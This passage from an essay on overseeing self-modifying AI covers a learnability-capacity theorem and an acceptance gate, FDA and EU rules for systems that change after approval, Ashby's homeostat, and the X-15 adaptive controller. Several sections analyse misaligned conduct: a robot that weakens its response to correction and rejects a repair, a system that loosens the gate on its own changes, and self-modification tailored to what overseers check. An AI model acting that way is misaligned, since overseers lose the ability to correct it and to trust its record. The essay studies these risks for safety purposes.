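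Limiting each part separately doesn't always limit the whole. If the robot also raises a to 0.9 when c is 0.3, its speed under regular correction settles at 5.5 km/h, even though c has stayed within its permitted range.

### How much a sample can tell a learner

Wang and colleagues (2025) prove what the limit must be to preserve one guarantee, that a system can learn from a finite number of examples. Their proof uses two ideas from learning theory.

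A learner sees some examples and picks a rule from a class of candidate rules. It can count how often a rule is wrong on those examples, but what matters is how often the rule will be wrong on new ones. The class is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if some method, given enough examples, will almost always pick a rule nearly as good as the best in the class. More exactly, for any small ε and δ there must be a number of examples that ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ,

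R(chosen rule) ≤ R(best rule in the class) + ε

where R is the error rate on new examples. The same number has to be enough whatever source the examples come from, which is why theorists call the guarantee "distribution-free".

Whether a class is learnable depends on how flexible it is. Its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, each rule in a class might choose a cut-off on a line and label the points on one side plus and those on the other side minus. These rules can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points plus, minus, plus, so the VC dimension is two.

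A class that can label ten examples in every way will fit ten coin tosses perfectly. A perfect score on ten examples is then no evidence that the learner has found anything. With more examples than that, the score starts to mean something. If the VC dimension is K and there are n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the measured error rate is within roughly

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

of the true error rate, for every rule in the class at once. (The exact result has a constant in front, taken as one in the figures below.)

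### Switching the optimizer and raising the degree

Wang and colleagues give an example of a learner that changes itself in two ways. It labels numbers between −1 and 1 by fitting a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a highest power d, called the degree. The label is plus wherever the polynomial is positive.

A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times. It can't give alternating labels to d + 2 points, because that would take d + 1 crossings, but it can label d + 1 points in any way, so the VC dimension is d + 1. The table shows how many examples are needed for a 95% probability that every curve's measured error rate is within ten percentage points of its true rate.

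| Highest degree | VC dimension | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 9 | 10 | 1,300 |
| 99 | 100 | 10,300 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 100,300 |

At each step the learner may switch to another update rule (optimizer) from its menu, and it raises the degree by one whenever doing so improves its score.

Switching the optimizer changes how the learner searches. Two optimizers may end up at different curves, but they search the same set. Raising the degree adds curves to that set and removes none.

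Suppose the labels on 20 examples are coin tosses. A straight line gets some of them right by chance. Higher-degree curves never fit worse and usually fit better, and by degree 19 some curve fits all twenty. The learner's score on these examples never fell as the degree rose, yet its error rate on new examples is still 50%. If new examples keep arriving and nothing caps the degree, the learner can keep raising it to fit them. With a cap at degree 9, about 1,300 examples would be enough to show that no allowed curve does much better than chance.

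### The capacity theorem

Wang and colleagues consider the pool of all rules available in at least one version in the reachable set. They prove that this pool is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

Both halves of the proof apply classical results to the pool. If the pool's VC dimension is a finite number K, the formula above holds for every rule in the pool at once, so it holds for whichever version the system becomes, even if the system chose that version by looking at the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, its rules can label arbitrarily large sets of examples in every possible way, so no number of examples is enough for every possible source.

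The overseer has to limit the whole pool of versions a system can move between, because limiting each version separately may achieve nothing. For example, there are 1,024 ways to give each of ten points one of two labels. Suppose a system has one version for each of these labellings, and each version can produce only that labelling. Each version has a VC dimension of zero, since it can't label even a single point in two ways. But because the system can move between versions, it can label the ten points in any of the 1,024 ways.

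A change of update rule therefore doesn't by itself break the guarantee, because every update rule on the menu searches the same class and the pool doesn't grow. This is consistent with the third view, on which a system that rewrites its update rule is the most worrying kind, because PAC learnability means only that *some* method could learn well from the class. To get the benefit, a system has to finish at or near the rule that best fits its examples, and a bad update rule may stop somewhere else. So bounded capacity doesn't ensure teachability. For example, the robot's possible speeds form a very simple class that almost any method could learn, yet with c at 0.004 the robot still barely responds to correction.

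Because the formula covers every rule in the pool, an overseer with enough examples can tell from the measured error rate whether an update rule has led the system to a poor rule. Wang and colleagues warn that a system choosing between update rules on little evidence can overfit the choice itself and do worse later.

Wang and colleagues count any memory the system looks things up in as part of the class. An agent with frozen weights can therefore lose the theorem's guarantee if it is allowed to add to its notes without limit, but a model that edits its own weights inside a network of fixed size can't. The weights of the model that did this in November 2026 have at most 2 to the power of 432 billion settings, and labelling k examples in every possible way takes at least 2 to the power of k different rules. The VC dimension is therefore no more than 432 billion, however the model edits itself.

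That figure also shows that a finite bound can be of little use. By the formula, bringing every rule's measured error within ten percentage points of its true error could take 43 trillion independent examples. Any real computer has a finite memory, so any system running on one has a finite VC dimension and technically always meets the theorem's condition. In practice, the bound is useful only if the cap is small compared with the amount of data, so Wang and colleagues let the cap depend on the number of examples.

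They also accept that large networks often learn far better than these worst-case formulas predict. They reply that a fixed network may be lucky in this way, but that the luck may not last for a system that keeps enlarging itself. That is a fair argument for having a cap, but it doesn't show that a system without one will fail. The proof that a system *will* exceed every limit also assumes that its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. A learner whose utility depended only on fitting its 20 coin tosses would gain nothing by going beyond degree 19.

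A system can also harm itself by shrinking, and a ceiling on capacity does not prevent this. For example, rules of the form "x is at least k", where k can be any whole number, are easy to learn because their VC dimension is only one. But a learner that has cut its lasting memory down to 100 states can represent at most 100 values of k, so for some targets it will make errors however many examples it sees.

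### A gate with two conditions

To keep a system within the theorem's safe limits, Wang and colleagues propose that it accept a change to itself only if the change passes two tests.

1. The new version must do better than the old one on *validation data*, examples kept apart from the training data. The improvement must be at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely sampling error and τ is a margin chosen in advance.
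2. The rules available to the new version must all belong to a fixed class whose VC dimension is at most K. Someone has to choose that class before looking at the validation data.

Suppose ε is two percentage points and τ is one, so that a change must lower the measured error rate by at least five points. The present version is wrong on 20% of the validation examples, and a proposed version is wrong on 15%. Each figure could be off by up to two points. At worst, the old version's true error rate is 18% and the new one's is 17%, an improvement of one point. By the same reasoning, every change that passes improves the true error rate by at least one point.

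The first condition depends on the second because the formula for ε includes K. Without a cap, nobody could say how large a gain is large enough. A higher cap also requires more data. Keeping ε at two points takes 32,500 validation examples if K is 10, and 257,500 if K is 100. But the system can reuse the same examples any number of times, because the formula already covers every rule it could try.

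The gate also limits how many times the system can change. If the system starts with a true error rate of 20%, and no rule in the capped class does better than 5%, it can improve by one percentage point at most fifteen times.

All this makes the gate very conservative. The model that edited its own weights gained 6.6 points on 490 unseen problems. With so few problems, ε would be about nine points even if K were only one, so the gate would have required a gain of more than 18 points and rejected an edit that may well have been an improvement. Rejecting such edits is a serious disadvantage for a company racing its competitors.

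### Keeping the gate out of the system's reach

The guarantee holds only while the gate is unchanged. A system that could edit the gate might lower the required gain, raise the cap or replace the validation examples with easier ones. If the system keeps whatever raises its score, and a looser gate lets through more changes that do so, it will tend to keep changes that loosen the gate, even if it has no wish to escape oversight. The delivery robot rejected the engineer's repair for a similar reason.

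Wang and colleagues mention three ways to protect the gate. Designers can make it unchangeable, have something outside the system enforce it, or put a further gate in front of any change to the first one. The third option leads to a regress, because the further gate needs protecting too. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring every change to a gate to come with a proof that the cap on the reachable set still holds, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

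Requiring a fixed gate is less demanding than requiring a fixed system. The weights, the update rule and even the network's wiring may change during use, as long as the test for accepting changes stays the same. In terms of Ashby's 1962 argument, the gate is one part of the larger, unchanging rule. The overseer wrote this part, and it is short enough for them to read and reason about.

### What the guarantee leaves out

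The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. Systems in use rarely have such data. A company's applicants, for example, change from year to year, and a hiring system gets outcome data only for the people it shortlisted, so its own decisions shape what it learns next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and think the idea of a capped reachable set may carry over to such cases, but other statistical tools would have to replace the formulas.

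Someone also has to work out the capacity of each proposed version. For polynomials, this means finding the degree. For an agent that rewrites its code, adds tools and reorganizes its memory at once, there may be no usable method. An estimate that is valid for each change separately may fail for the combination, as the limit on c did when a was free to vary. Wang and colleagues call this the key open problem.

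Being able to learn does not make a system safe. The error rate is an average over examples of a task that someone has chosen. Suppose a diagnostic system's error rate rises from 10% to 90% for the one patient in a hundred with a rare condition, but falls by 1.8 points for the other 99%. The average still improves by about one point, so the change passes the gate. A system learning to write fraudulent emails could also pass at every step as it got better at fraud.

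These objections are weaker against the general method than against the particular theorem. An overseer can pick some other property, such as c never falling below 0.3, and accept only changes that preserve it. It is hard to find a property that is worth having and that someone can check for every permitted change.

### Change control plans for medical devices

Medical device regulators have adopted a similar arrangement. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from new data could therefore require repeated applications.

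Manufacturers long avoided the problem by selling "locked" algorithms, which can't change over time, instead of adaptive ones, which keep learning. When the FDA finalized its guidance in December 2024, the trade publication Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. The agency had proposed a solution in 2019, the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress put such plans into law at the end of 2022.

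The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make and assesses the benefits and risks. It also explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the version reissued in August 2025 works the same way.

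The plans don't depend on a sharp distinction between locked and adaptive devices. A manufacturer states how often updates will happen, from once a year or less to continuously, and whether people or software will implement them. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, which it also calls "continuous learning", and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a program that watches patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original device's. In one scenario, retraining cuts false alarms and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer can release the update. In another, the retrained program can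 predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must apply again before advertising this improvement, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

Comparing each update with the *original* device limits the total loss in performance. Suppose the original catches 95% of emergencies and the margin is two points. Sensitivity can then never fall below 93%, however many updates there are. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could each lose two points and reduce sensitivity to 75%. The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version.

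Much of this resembles the two-part gate. The manufacturer keeps test data away from the people developing the model, sets the pass mark in advance, and must commit to abandoning a change that fails for reasons it can't resolve. The guidance sets no cap on capacity, and a plan may even include changes to the number of layers in a network. But the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes, which has some of the same effect as a cap because it limits in advance what the device can become. The FDA also asks about subgroups of patients, which the theorem's average error rate would overlook.

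A plan can cover a change to the update rule. In its questions for manufacturers, the FDA lists "loss functions" and "optimization methods" among the parts that a plan might modify, and it asks for the reason for each change. So a manufacturer could get approval in advance to replace one optimizer with another or to change the score that guides training. A device that automatically selected from a list of optimizers in the plan might also qualify if the manufacturer tested each result as planned, though the guidance doesn't discuss this case. A device that generated an unlisted optimizer would be outside its plan.

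The plan is much harder to change. The FDA expects that altering it will generally require a new application, so the device cannot change the plan on its own, and the manufacturer largely cannot either. The guidance only makes recommendations, but the law behind it is binding. Departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

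### The EU's exception for systems that go on learning

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer goes on using the system. It makes an exception for planned changes if the provider "pre-determined" them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Neither the article nor the recital that explains it mentions update rules, but both are broad enough to include them. The article refers to changes to the system "and its performance", and Recital 128, in the European Commission's text, to changes to "the algorithm and the performance". The word "pre-determined" is harder to interpret. It makes more sense to read it as covering changes within limits that the provider has described and the assessment has examined, because requiring the provider to specify each change exactly would make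 the exception nearly useless. Nobody can list in advance what a system will learn from data that don't exist yet. Under this broader reading, a switch between listed update rules could be exempt, but a new rule that the system devised itself would not be.

The exception requires the provider to fix the changes beforehand but, unlike an American plan, doesn't itself require a test each time the system changes. Other parts of the Act require providers to monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this monitoring.

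*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left the exception unchanged and wrote the agreed postponement into law. The requirements that an assessment would check now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also requires outside assessment bodies to state which kinds of AI they are applying to assess. One kind is "AI systems that learn from their environment", so European law already treats assessing such systems as a distinct expertise.

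Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A self-modifying hiring system that a private company buys in November 2027 will therefore never have been assessed, and there will be no list of predetermined changes to compare its later changes with. If it replaces its own update rule a year later, someone will have to decide whether a change that a system makes to itself can count as a significant change in its design.

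## How trained networks differ from Ashby's homeostat

Ashby's homeostat rewired itself whenever it went wrong, but this was not a change in its design, because Ashby had designed it to rewire itself. How far the same reasoning applies to self-modifying AI depends on how much a trained network has in common with the homeostat, which was made of four magnets and four rotary switches.

### Four magnets and four switches

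In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) tried to explain how a kitten that at first may walk almost into a fire learns to sit at a comfortable distance from it. He assumed that the kitten's brain is a machine, and the homeostat was a working demonstration of his answer.

Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that swung like a compass needle. The further a needle swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the other three, pushing their needles one way or the other. Rotary switches, one in each unit, set the direction and strength of these pushes. Each switch had 25 positions, with settings Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers, so the four switches gave 390,625 combinations.

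After a disturbance, the needles returned to the centre with some combinations of settings and swung outwards faster and faster with others. The needle positions were the machine's essential variables, the quantities that had to stay within limits, in this case about 45° either side of the centre. When a needle passed that limit, its unit's switch moved on one position, then another every two or three seconds until the needle came back.

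In one run, Ashby used only two of the units:

1. At the start, an upward movement of needle 2 pushed needle 1 up, and an upward movement of needle 1 pushed needle 2 down. Every movement came back as a push the other way, so both needles settled at the centre.
2. The operator reversed the connection from unit 1 to unit 2. Each movement now came back as a push in the same direction, and the needles swung out past their limits.
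3. The switch in unit 1 moved on one position. The new setting happened to reverse the effect of needle 2 on needle 1.
4. Movements again came back as pushes the other way. The needles returned to the centre, and the switch stayed where it was.

When the operator reversed the connection again, the switch had to move three times before the needles settled.

Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it abandons any setting that takes its essential variables out of bounds and keeps the first one that doesn't. An ordinary automatic pilot isn't ultrastable. If a mechanic connects it the wrong way round to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft, it makes every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the aircraft passed a limit, and would then try other settings. The homeostat could also cope with complications that Ashby hadn't thought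 of when building it. When he joined two of its needles with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, the machine became unstable and then found new settings that worked.

The only randomness in the homeostat was in the table of numbers, although people often describe the machine as searching at random. Once Ashby had built it, each switch went through its positions in a fixed order. The positions of the needles and switches therefore determined everything the machine did next, and its rule for changing a setting never changed. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, about a version on wheels, follows the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden in describing each reconfiguration as producing, in effect, "a new machine". This is true if only the needles count as the machine, but if the switches are also included as variables, it is the same machine throughout. In 1962 Ashby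 argued the same of all machines.

### Why everything can't succeed at once

Ashby knew that this method would be too slow for a brain. A kitten can't use a solution that takes a million attempts to find, and the search time rises very quickly with the size of the machine.

Ashby worked out an example with N = 1,000 variables, each with a chance of p = ½ of becoming stable in any given second. If they all have to become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, which is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they become stable one after another, and each stays stable while the next one searches, the average wait is N/p, or 2,000 seconds, which is about 33 minutes. (Ashby's book mistakenly gives 8 minutes.) If they all search at the same time without affecting one another, half of those remaining succeed every second, and the process takes about ten seconds.

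Ashby's remedy was therefore to let a machine keep its partial successes. He compared this to a crystal growing in a solution. Billions of molecules will never fall into place together by chance, but a single molecule can join a crystal that has begun to form, whatever the others are doing.

The drawback of this remedy is that a machine made of completely separate parts can't deal with surroundings in which everything affects everything else. Ashby spent much of the rest of the book on machines whose parts interact only some of the time.

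### What a system modifies

Florentin Koch's *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) offers a way to compare the homeostat with modern AI. It separates the rules a system acts on, the mechanism that changes those rules, and the criterion for choosing between changes. This gives four classes. In a *fixed* system, only the state changes. A *local* change alters a low-level rule, such as a weight. A *structural* change alters a control rule or the mechanism of change, and an *evaluative* change alters the criterion.

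| System | What changes in use | What stays the same | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Switch positions | The rule for moving a switch, and the 45° limits | Local |
| Fixed-weight network | Activations | Weights | Fixed |
| Network that updates its weights in use | Some or all weights | Update rule and loss | Local |
| System that edits its update rule | The way it produces changes | The tests that its changes must pass | Structural |
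| System that edits its criterion | The criterion | Whatever judges the new criterion | Evaluative, if nothing outside decides |

The homeostat is in the same class as a network that keeps training while in use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, a language model that updates one weight matrix in each of many layers as it reads, while its other weights stay fixed.

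Systems that edit how they change go further than the homeostat did. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built as programs around a frozen language model. One part of the program does the tasks, and another part rewrites the whole program, including itself. The system can therefore change even though the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers kept control of the tests that scored each new version.

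A network can also learn its own algorithm for updating its weights, as does Hope, a design presented in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). In *VisionHOPE* (2026), a version for images, what the network stores and how fast it learns change together as it takes in more of its input. The network was unstable until its designers added a control on the size of the update steps.

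Koch knows of no uncontroversial AI example of an evaluative change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the nearest, a system in which AI agents improve alongside the AI judges that grade them. One judge grades all the work for a period, after which another judge can replace it, but only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers. Replacing the judge changes the agents' criterion but not the test for judges. In some runs, the researchers also rewarded new judges for rejecting work that the old judge had accepted, so part of the test for judges came from the system's own history.

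Koch explains why clear examples are hard to find. A system that approves a new criterion does so using either its old criterion or some other one. Whichever it uses governs the decision and has to stay fixed while the system makes it, although that criterion may change later.

The class also depends on where the system boundary is drawn. When an outside program trains a model, the model isn't modifying itself. The model and the training program together do count as a self-modifying system, in the local class. Koch adds that widening the boundary doesn't give the original model any new power over itself. If a company automatically retrains its chatbot every night, the chatbot is a fixed-weight system during the day, while the company's whole operation is self-modifying. A regulator who approves "the system" has to specify whether that means the chatbot or the whole operation.

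People can agree on the boundary and still disagree about what counts as a rule. The frozen network that learned to play slot machines is fixed if only its weights count as rules. According to Koch's discussion, it is local if a strategy held in its activations also counts and its way of learning stays the same, but Koch's summary lists networks of this type as structural. The homeostat is easier to classify because anyone can see which part is a switch.

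Koch suggests that an overseer who can't tell from a system's parts whether a change is local or structural can give the system several new tasks and watch how it learns them. A local change should affect what the system has learned, while a structural change should affect how it learns across all the tasks. *Layered Mutability* (2026) makes the related point that self-modification becomes dangerous when it goes deeper than overseers can observe.

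### Blind search and directed search

When a homeostat setting failed, nothing indicated which one to try next, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight. This solves Ashby's problem of scale differently, because each weight can improve slightly at every step even while the others are still wrong.

Calculating which way to change the weights gives gradient descent a large advantage. One alternative is to nudge each weight and see what happens, but *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) shows that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites a comparison on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. After 50,000 updates, the network reached 92.3% accuracy with random nudges and 97.7% with gradient descent. Even the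 nudging method searched less blindly than the homeostat, since it used the result of each nudge to choose the next step.

Blind search can also work well if it starts from a trained network. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took pretrained language models and made thousands of versions by adding random noise to all their weights. They kept the versions that scored best on a task and combined their answers by voting. For the same amount of training compute, this mostly matched or beat the standard methods. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search, which tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models and found versions of 12 of them that did better on a set of school maths problems.

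It is unclear how much of this success comes from the changed weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained the same gains by working on the models' outputs without changing their weights. But if Gan and Isola are even partly right, a self-modifying system built on a trained model could improve itself by luck, without understanding anything about its weights.

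This weakens an argument someone might draw from Ashby, that a very large machine could never find a useful way to change itself. His calculation applies to a search that is blind, starts from scratch and has to get everything right at once, and self-modifying AI systems need not search that way.

### Thousands of settings and billions of weights

An inspector could have tested all 390,625 combinations of the homeostat's switch positions in about eleven days, at two and a half seconds each. The inspector would then have known every form the machine could take and which forms were stable. Ashby's point that a changing machine follows one larger, unchanging rule is therefore useful in practice for the homeostat, but much less useful for a network with 27 billion weights.

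Ashby's second argument is about size. He filled grids of different sizes with random numbers, treated each grid as the connections between a system's variables, and checked whether the system was stable. The results suggested that large systems assembled at random are rarely stable, and he recommended assuming that any large system is unstable until someone shows otherwise.

This argument is weaker for trained networks, since nobody assembles them at random. Gan and Isola found that random changes improved a model's score on a task more often in larger models, across a family ranging from half a billion to 32 billion weights. Larger networks seem to tolerate random changes better, which is the opposite of what Ashby's grids suggest.

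In the same experiments, most of the improved versions were specialists, and the changes that helped most with one task tended to make the model worse at others. This gives an overseer a different reason to worry, because a system that keeps any edit that raises its maths score may be losing an ability that nobody is testing. The homeostat couldn't fail this way, because all its essential variables had limits and any one of them going outside its limits could set off a change.

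### Stopping when it works

The homeostat changed its settings only when a needle went out of bounds. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as two loops running at different speeds. The fast loop moves the needles, while the slow loop changes the settings after a failure and keeps the new ones even when the disturbance that caused the failure has gone.

This arrangement is convenient for an overseer because every movement of a switch is a sign that something went wrong and that earlier tests may no longer apply. As long as the switches do not move, the connections are the ones the overseer tested.

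Gradient descent has no such resting point, because it adjusts the weights after successes as well as failures. Most AI systems still avoid the problem by not learning during use, as *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers on updating weights during use and describes the field as growing fast. An overseer who waits for such a system to settle before testing it may never get to test it.

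Ashby came to believe that every isolated machine of the kind he studied moves towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander indefinitely. An AI system in use isn't isolated anyway, because it keeps receiving new inputs.

A machine like the homeostat, which stops at the first adequate setting, also does not look for a better one. Suppose the delivery robot kept its settings as long as it completed twenty deliveries a day. If it managed twenty while slowing down whenever people corrected it, it would not change its weight on correction. A robot that always tries to complete more deliveries keeps searching, and one way it finds to complete more is to lower that weight. So the homeostat's good behaviour is poor evidence about systems that always try to raise a score. Engineers could make an AI system more like the homeostat by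 freezing its weights until some measurement went out of bounds.

Ashby admitted that the homeostat could respond only after a failure. He imagined connecting it to a relay that would release a powerful spring if the machine ever passed through one particular state. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, and the spring would wreck it. A network that trains continually can learn from near misses, or from records of other people's accidents, so this weakness applies less to it.

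### Keeping old solutions

When the homeostat adapted to a new set of conditions, it lost its solution for the old set. If the original conditions came back, it had to start again from nothing. But when the operator kept switching between two sets of conditions, the machine eventually reached a setting that worked for both, and kept it.

The homeostat's random search becomes impractical when one setting must suit many environments. Ashby supposed that a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any one environment, and that finding one that does takes a second on average. Finding a setting that suits three environments would then take 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty would take more than three billion centuries.

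A chatbot with fixed weights has almost the reverse problem. Behrouz and colleagues compare today's language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Researchers are now trying to build systems that can keep old memories and form new ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys methods that store what a model encounters during use in the system, so that it affects later behaviour. Some of the work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* gives models a periodic "sleep", in which they transfer recent experience into their long-term weights.

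Networks that learn one thing after another often overwrite what they learned earlier, much as the homeostat did. In 1956, Ashby wrote in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that he had proved it necessary to separate the parts that learn. Hope has a comparable separation, with groups of weights that update at different speeds so that the slower groups retain older knowledge. Ashby's reasoning on this point applies well to trained networks, and modern experience strengthens it.

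Ashby's homeostat is a worse guide to what an overseer needs to know. Anyone who could see its needles and switches could ignore its past, because their positions determined what it would do next. In principle the same is true of a network's weights and activations. But people can't yet read everything a system has learned from its billions of weights, so an overseer also needs a record of what it learned from. Ashby's argument that a complete list of variables makes a system's history unnecessary therefore helps less in practice as the system learns more.

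### Who sets the limits

The homeostat's 45° limit was wired in, and no switch setting could change it. Ashby wrote that if the limits are in the wrong place, the system "may seek an inappropriate goal" or fail to act when it is in danger. He compared such a machine to a seven-year-old girl, otherwise healthy, who could not feel pain. Several times her mother smelled burning and found her leaning against a hot stove, unconcerned.

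If one of the 25 positions had also moved the limit out to 180°, the switch would have stopped there for good, even with the needle jammed against its stop, because nothing would have counted as a failure any more. The machine would have kept that position for the same reason it kept any other, which was that the needle stayed within the limits. An ultrastable machine that can move its own limits may therefore settle somewhere useless or harmful, which removes the main reason for trusting it.

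*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* applies ultrastability to AI agents by treating the objectives of a task as the essential variables. An inner loop brings the agent back to its goal when it drifts. If this keeps failing, an outer loop revises the agent's representation of the goal. That may be sensible if someone has described the goal badly, but the homeostat's outer loop changed its connections and left the limits on its essential variables fixed. Ashby's results therefore give no assurance about an agent that responds to failure by revising its goal.

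One good reason to let a criterion change is that a model in training can learn to exploit faults in a fixed reward. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a reward system that changes during training in response to the model's answers. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other so closely that both rely on the same shortcuts, unless something outside them keeps them grounded.

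Iacob and colleagues' fixed test for judges provides such grounding. They calculate that if the measured score of every candidate judge is within η of its exact score on the fixed examples, a new judge can be at most 2η worse than the one it replaces. These losses could add up over many replacements unless the original judge stays among the candidates. The FDA similarly wants manufacturers to keep comparing updates with the original device.

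The difference between a fixed limit and an editable one weakens any general claim that machines that change themselves will stay within bounds. It strengthens the fourth view, that the overseer has to fix something in place before the system starts to change.

### The overseer as one more disturbance

The homeostat had no model of people, so a push from the operator's finger had the same effect as a draught that moved the needle equally far. It therefore could not deceive an overseer. This makes two of Ashby's experiments more troubling, because they show how much can go wrong for an overseer even without deception.

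In Ashby's glass fibre experiment, the settings that the homeostat found with the fibre in place worked only while it was there, and the machine became unstable when the operator removed it. An AI system that adapts while people are checking all its actions could come to depend on the checks in the same way. In that case, its good record would be weak evidence that the checks could be safely removed.

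In the other experiment, the operator pushed needle 1 by the same amount again and again. At first each push sent needle 2 past its limit, so the switch in unit 2 moved to a new setting. After the fourth change, the new setting passed on so little of the push that needle 2 hardly moved, and the machine kept that setting. Ashby compared this to animals getting used to a repeated stimulus, such as a snail that stops withdrawing into its shell when someone keeps tapping lightly on the surface under it. If the pushes had been corrections, the homeostat's own changes would have made it hard to correct. This strengthens the third view's claim that a system can become unresponsive to correction without any motive to resist it.

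A trained network may also be able to represent the people who oversee it. If it can, the homeostat is no longer a guide, because a homeostat's inspector never has to consider that the machine might behave differently during an inspection. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents negotiate with an opponent, review both sides' moves, and rewrite their own instructions for the next round. If the other party were an overseer, a similar system could change itself in ways that depended on what the overseer checks.

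On Koch's account, a representation matters only if it helps to cause the system's change to itself. Finding signs of the overseer in a network's activations would not be enough to show this. Researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the system then modified itself differently.

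## What happened when aircraft controllers and AI systems changed themselves in use

Ashby's homeostat was a bench device, and a bad setting did no more than jam a needle. By December 1961, thirteen years after Ashby built it, a controller that adjusted its own settings was flying a rocket plane with a pilot aboard. Engineers call this *adaptive flight control*. The controller retunes itself in flight, using an update rule that they fixed beforehand. Adaptive flight control has a much longer history than self-modifying AI, including a fatal accident.

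### How the X-15's controller set its gains

The X-15 was an American research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and its rocket could then take it above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air.

A controller's *gain* is the strength of its response. If the aircraft is rolling one degree per second too fast and the controller moves the tail by half a degree to stop it, the gain is 0.5. The right gain depends on the density of the air. The tail has to move much further in thin air to have the same effect, so the gain should be high there. In thick air, a high gain makes every correction overshoot. The next correction, in the opposite direction, may overshoot further, and the aircraft starts to shake.

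Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96, built by Minneapolis-Honeywell, which set its own. It compared the aircraft's rate of turn with the rate that a simple built-in model gave for the pilot's stick movement, and moved the tail in proportion to the difference. The designers wanted the highest gain that was safe, because the aircraft would then follow the model closely. A slightly excessive gain causes a small, rapid oscillation, so the MH-96 raised its gain until this oscillation appeared and then held it at a low level. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the quantity that drove the gain as

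y = |Gδ| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would show, and k is a fixed threshold. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when it was negative.

The gain corresponds to a weight in a neural network, and the threshold is the criterion. Only the gain changed in flight. Engineers changed the update rule on the ground. For example, after the pilot's controls shook in simulator tests, the engineers made the gain fall faster when it was too high.

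The X-15-3's adaptive control system worked well for most of its life. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and rates the X-15-3 above the other two X-15s for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. The designers hadn't needed accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics. When an experimental coating made one side of the horizontal tail an inch thicker than the other, the aircraft handled as before.

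The same ability to compensate made faults harder to notice. Eight electronic components failed during the programme without affecting performance, and only maintenance technicians found them. Pilots were also uneasy at losing familiar cues. Lowering the landing gear normally tilts an aircraft slightly, and pilots take this as a sign that the gear has moved, but the MH-96 cancelled the tilt.

NASA also found that the gain was away from its ideal value most of the time. Pilots usually could not feel the difference, but some of the causes were worrying. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements could all resemble the oscillation that the MH-96 monitored, and so reduce the gain when the aircraft needed it. On the way down from high altitude, the gain stayed at its maximum for too long because slack in the mechanical linkage kept small movements from reaching the tail.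 No oscillation appeared until a larger disturbance took up the slack.

In the worst case, very large signals could saturate the electronics and hide the rapid oscillation. The gain then kept rising although the aircraft was already unstable. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost control of roll in this way. The update rule ran as its designers had written it, but it relied on a measurement that no longer indicated stability once the electronics were saturated.

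### The accident of 15 November 1967

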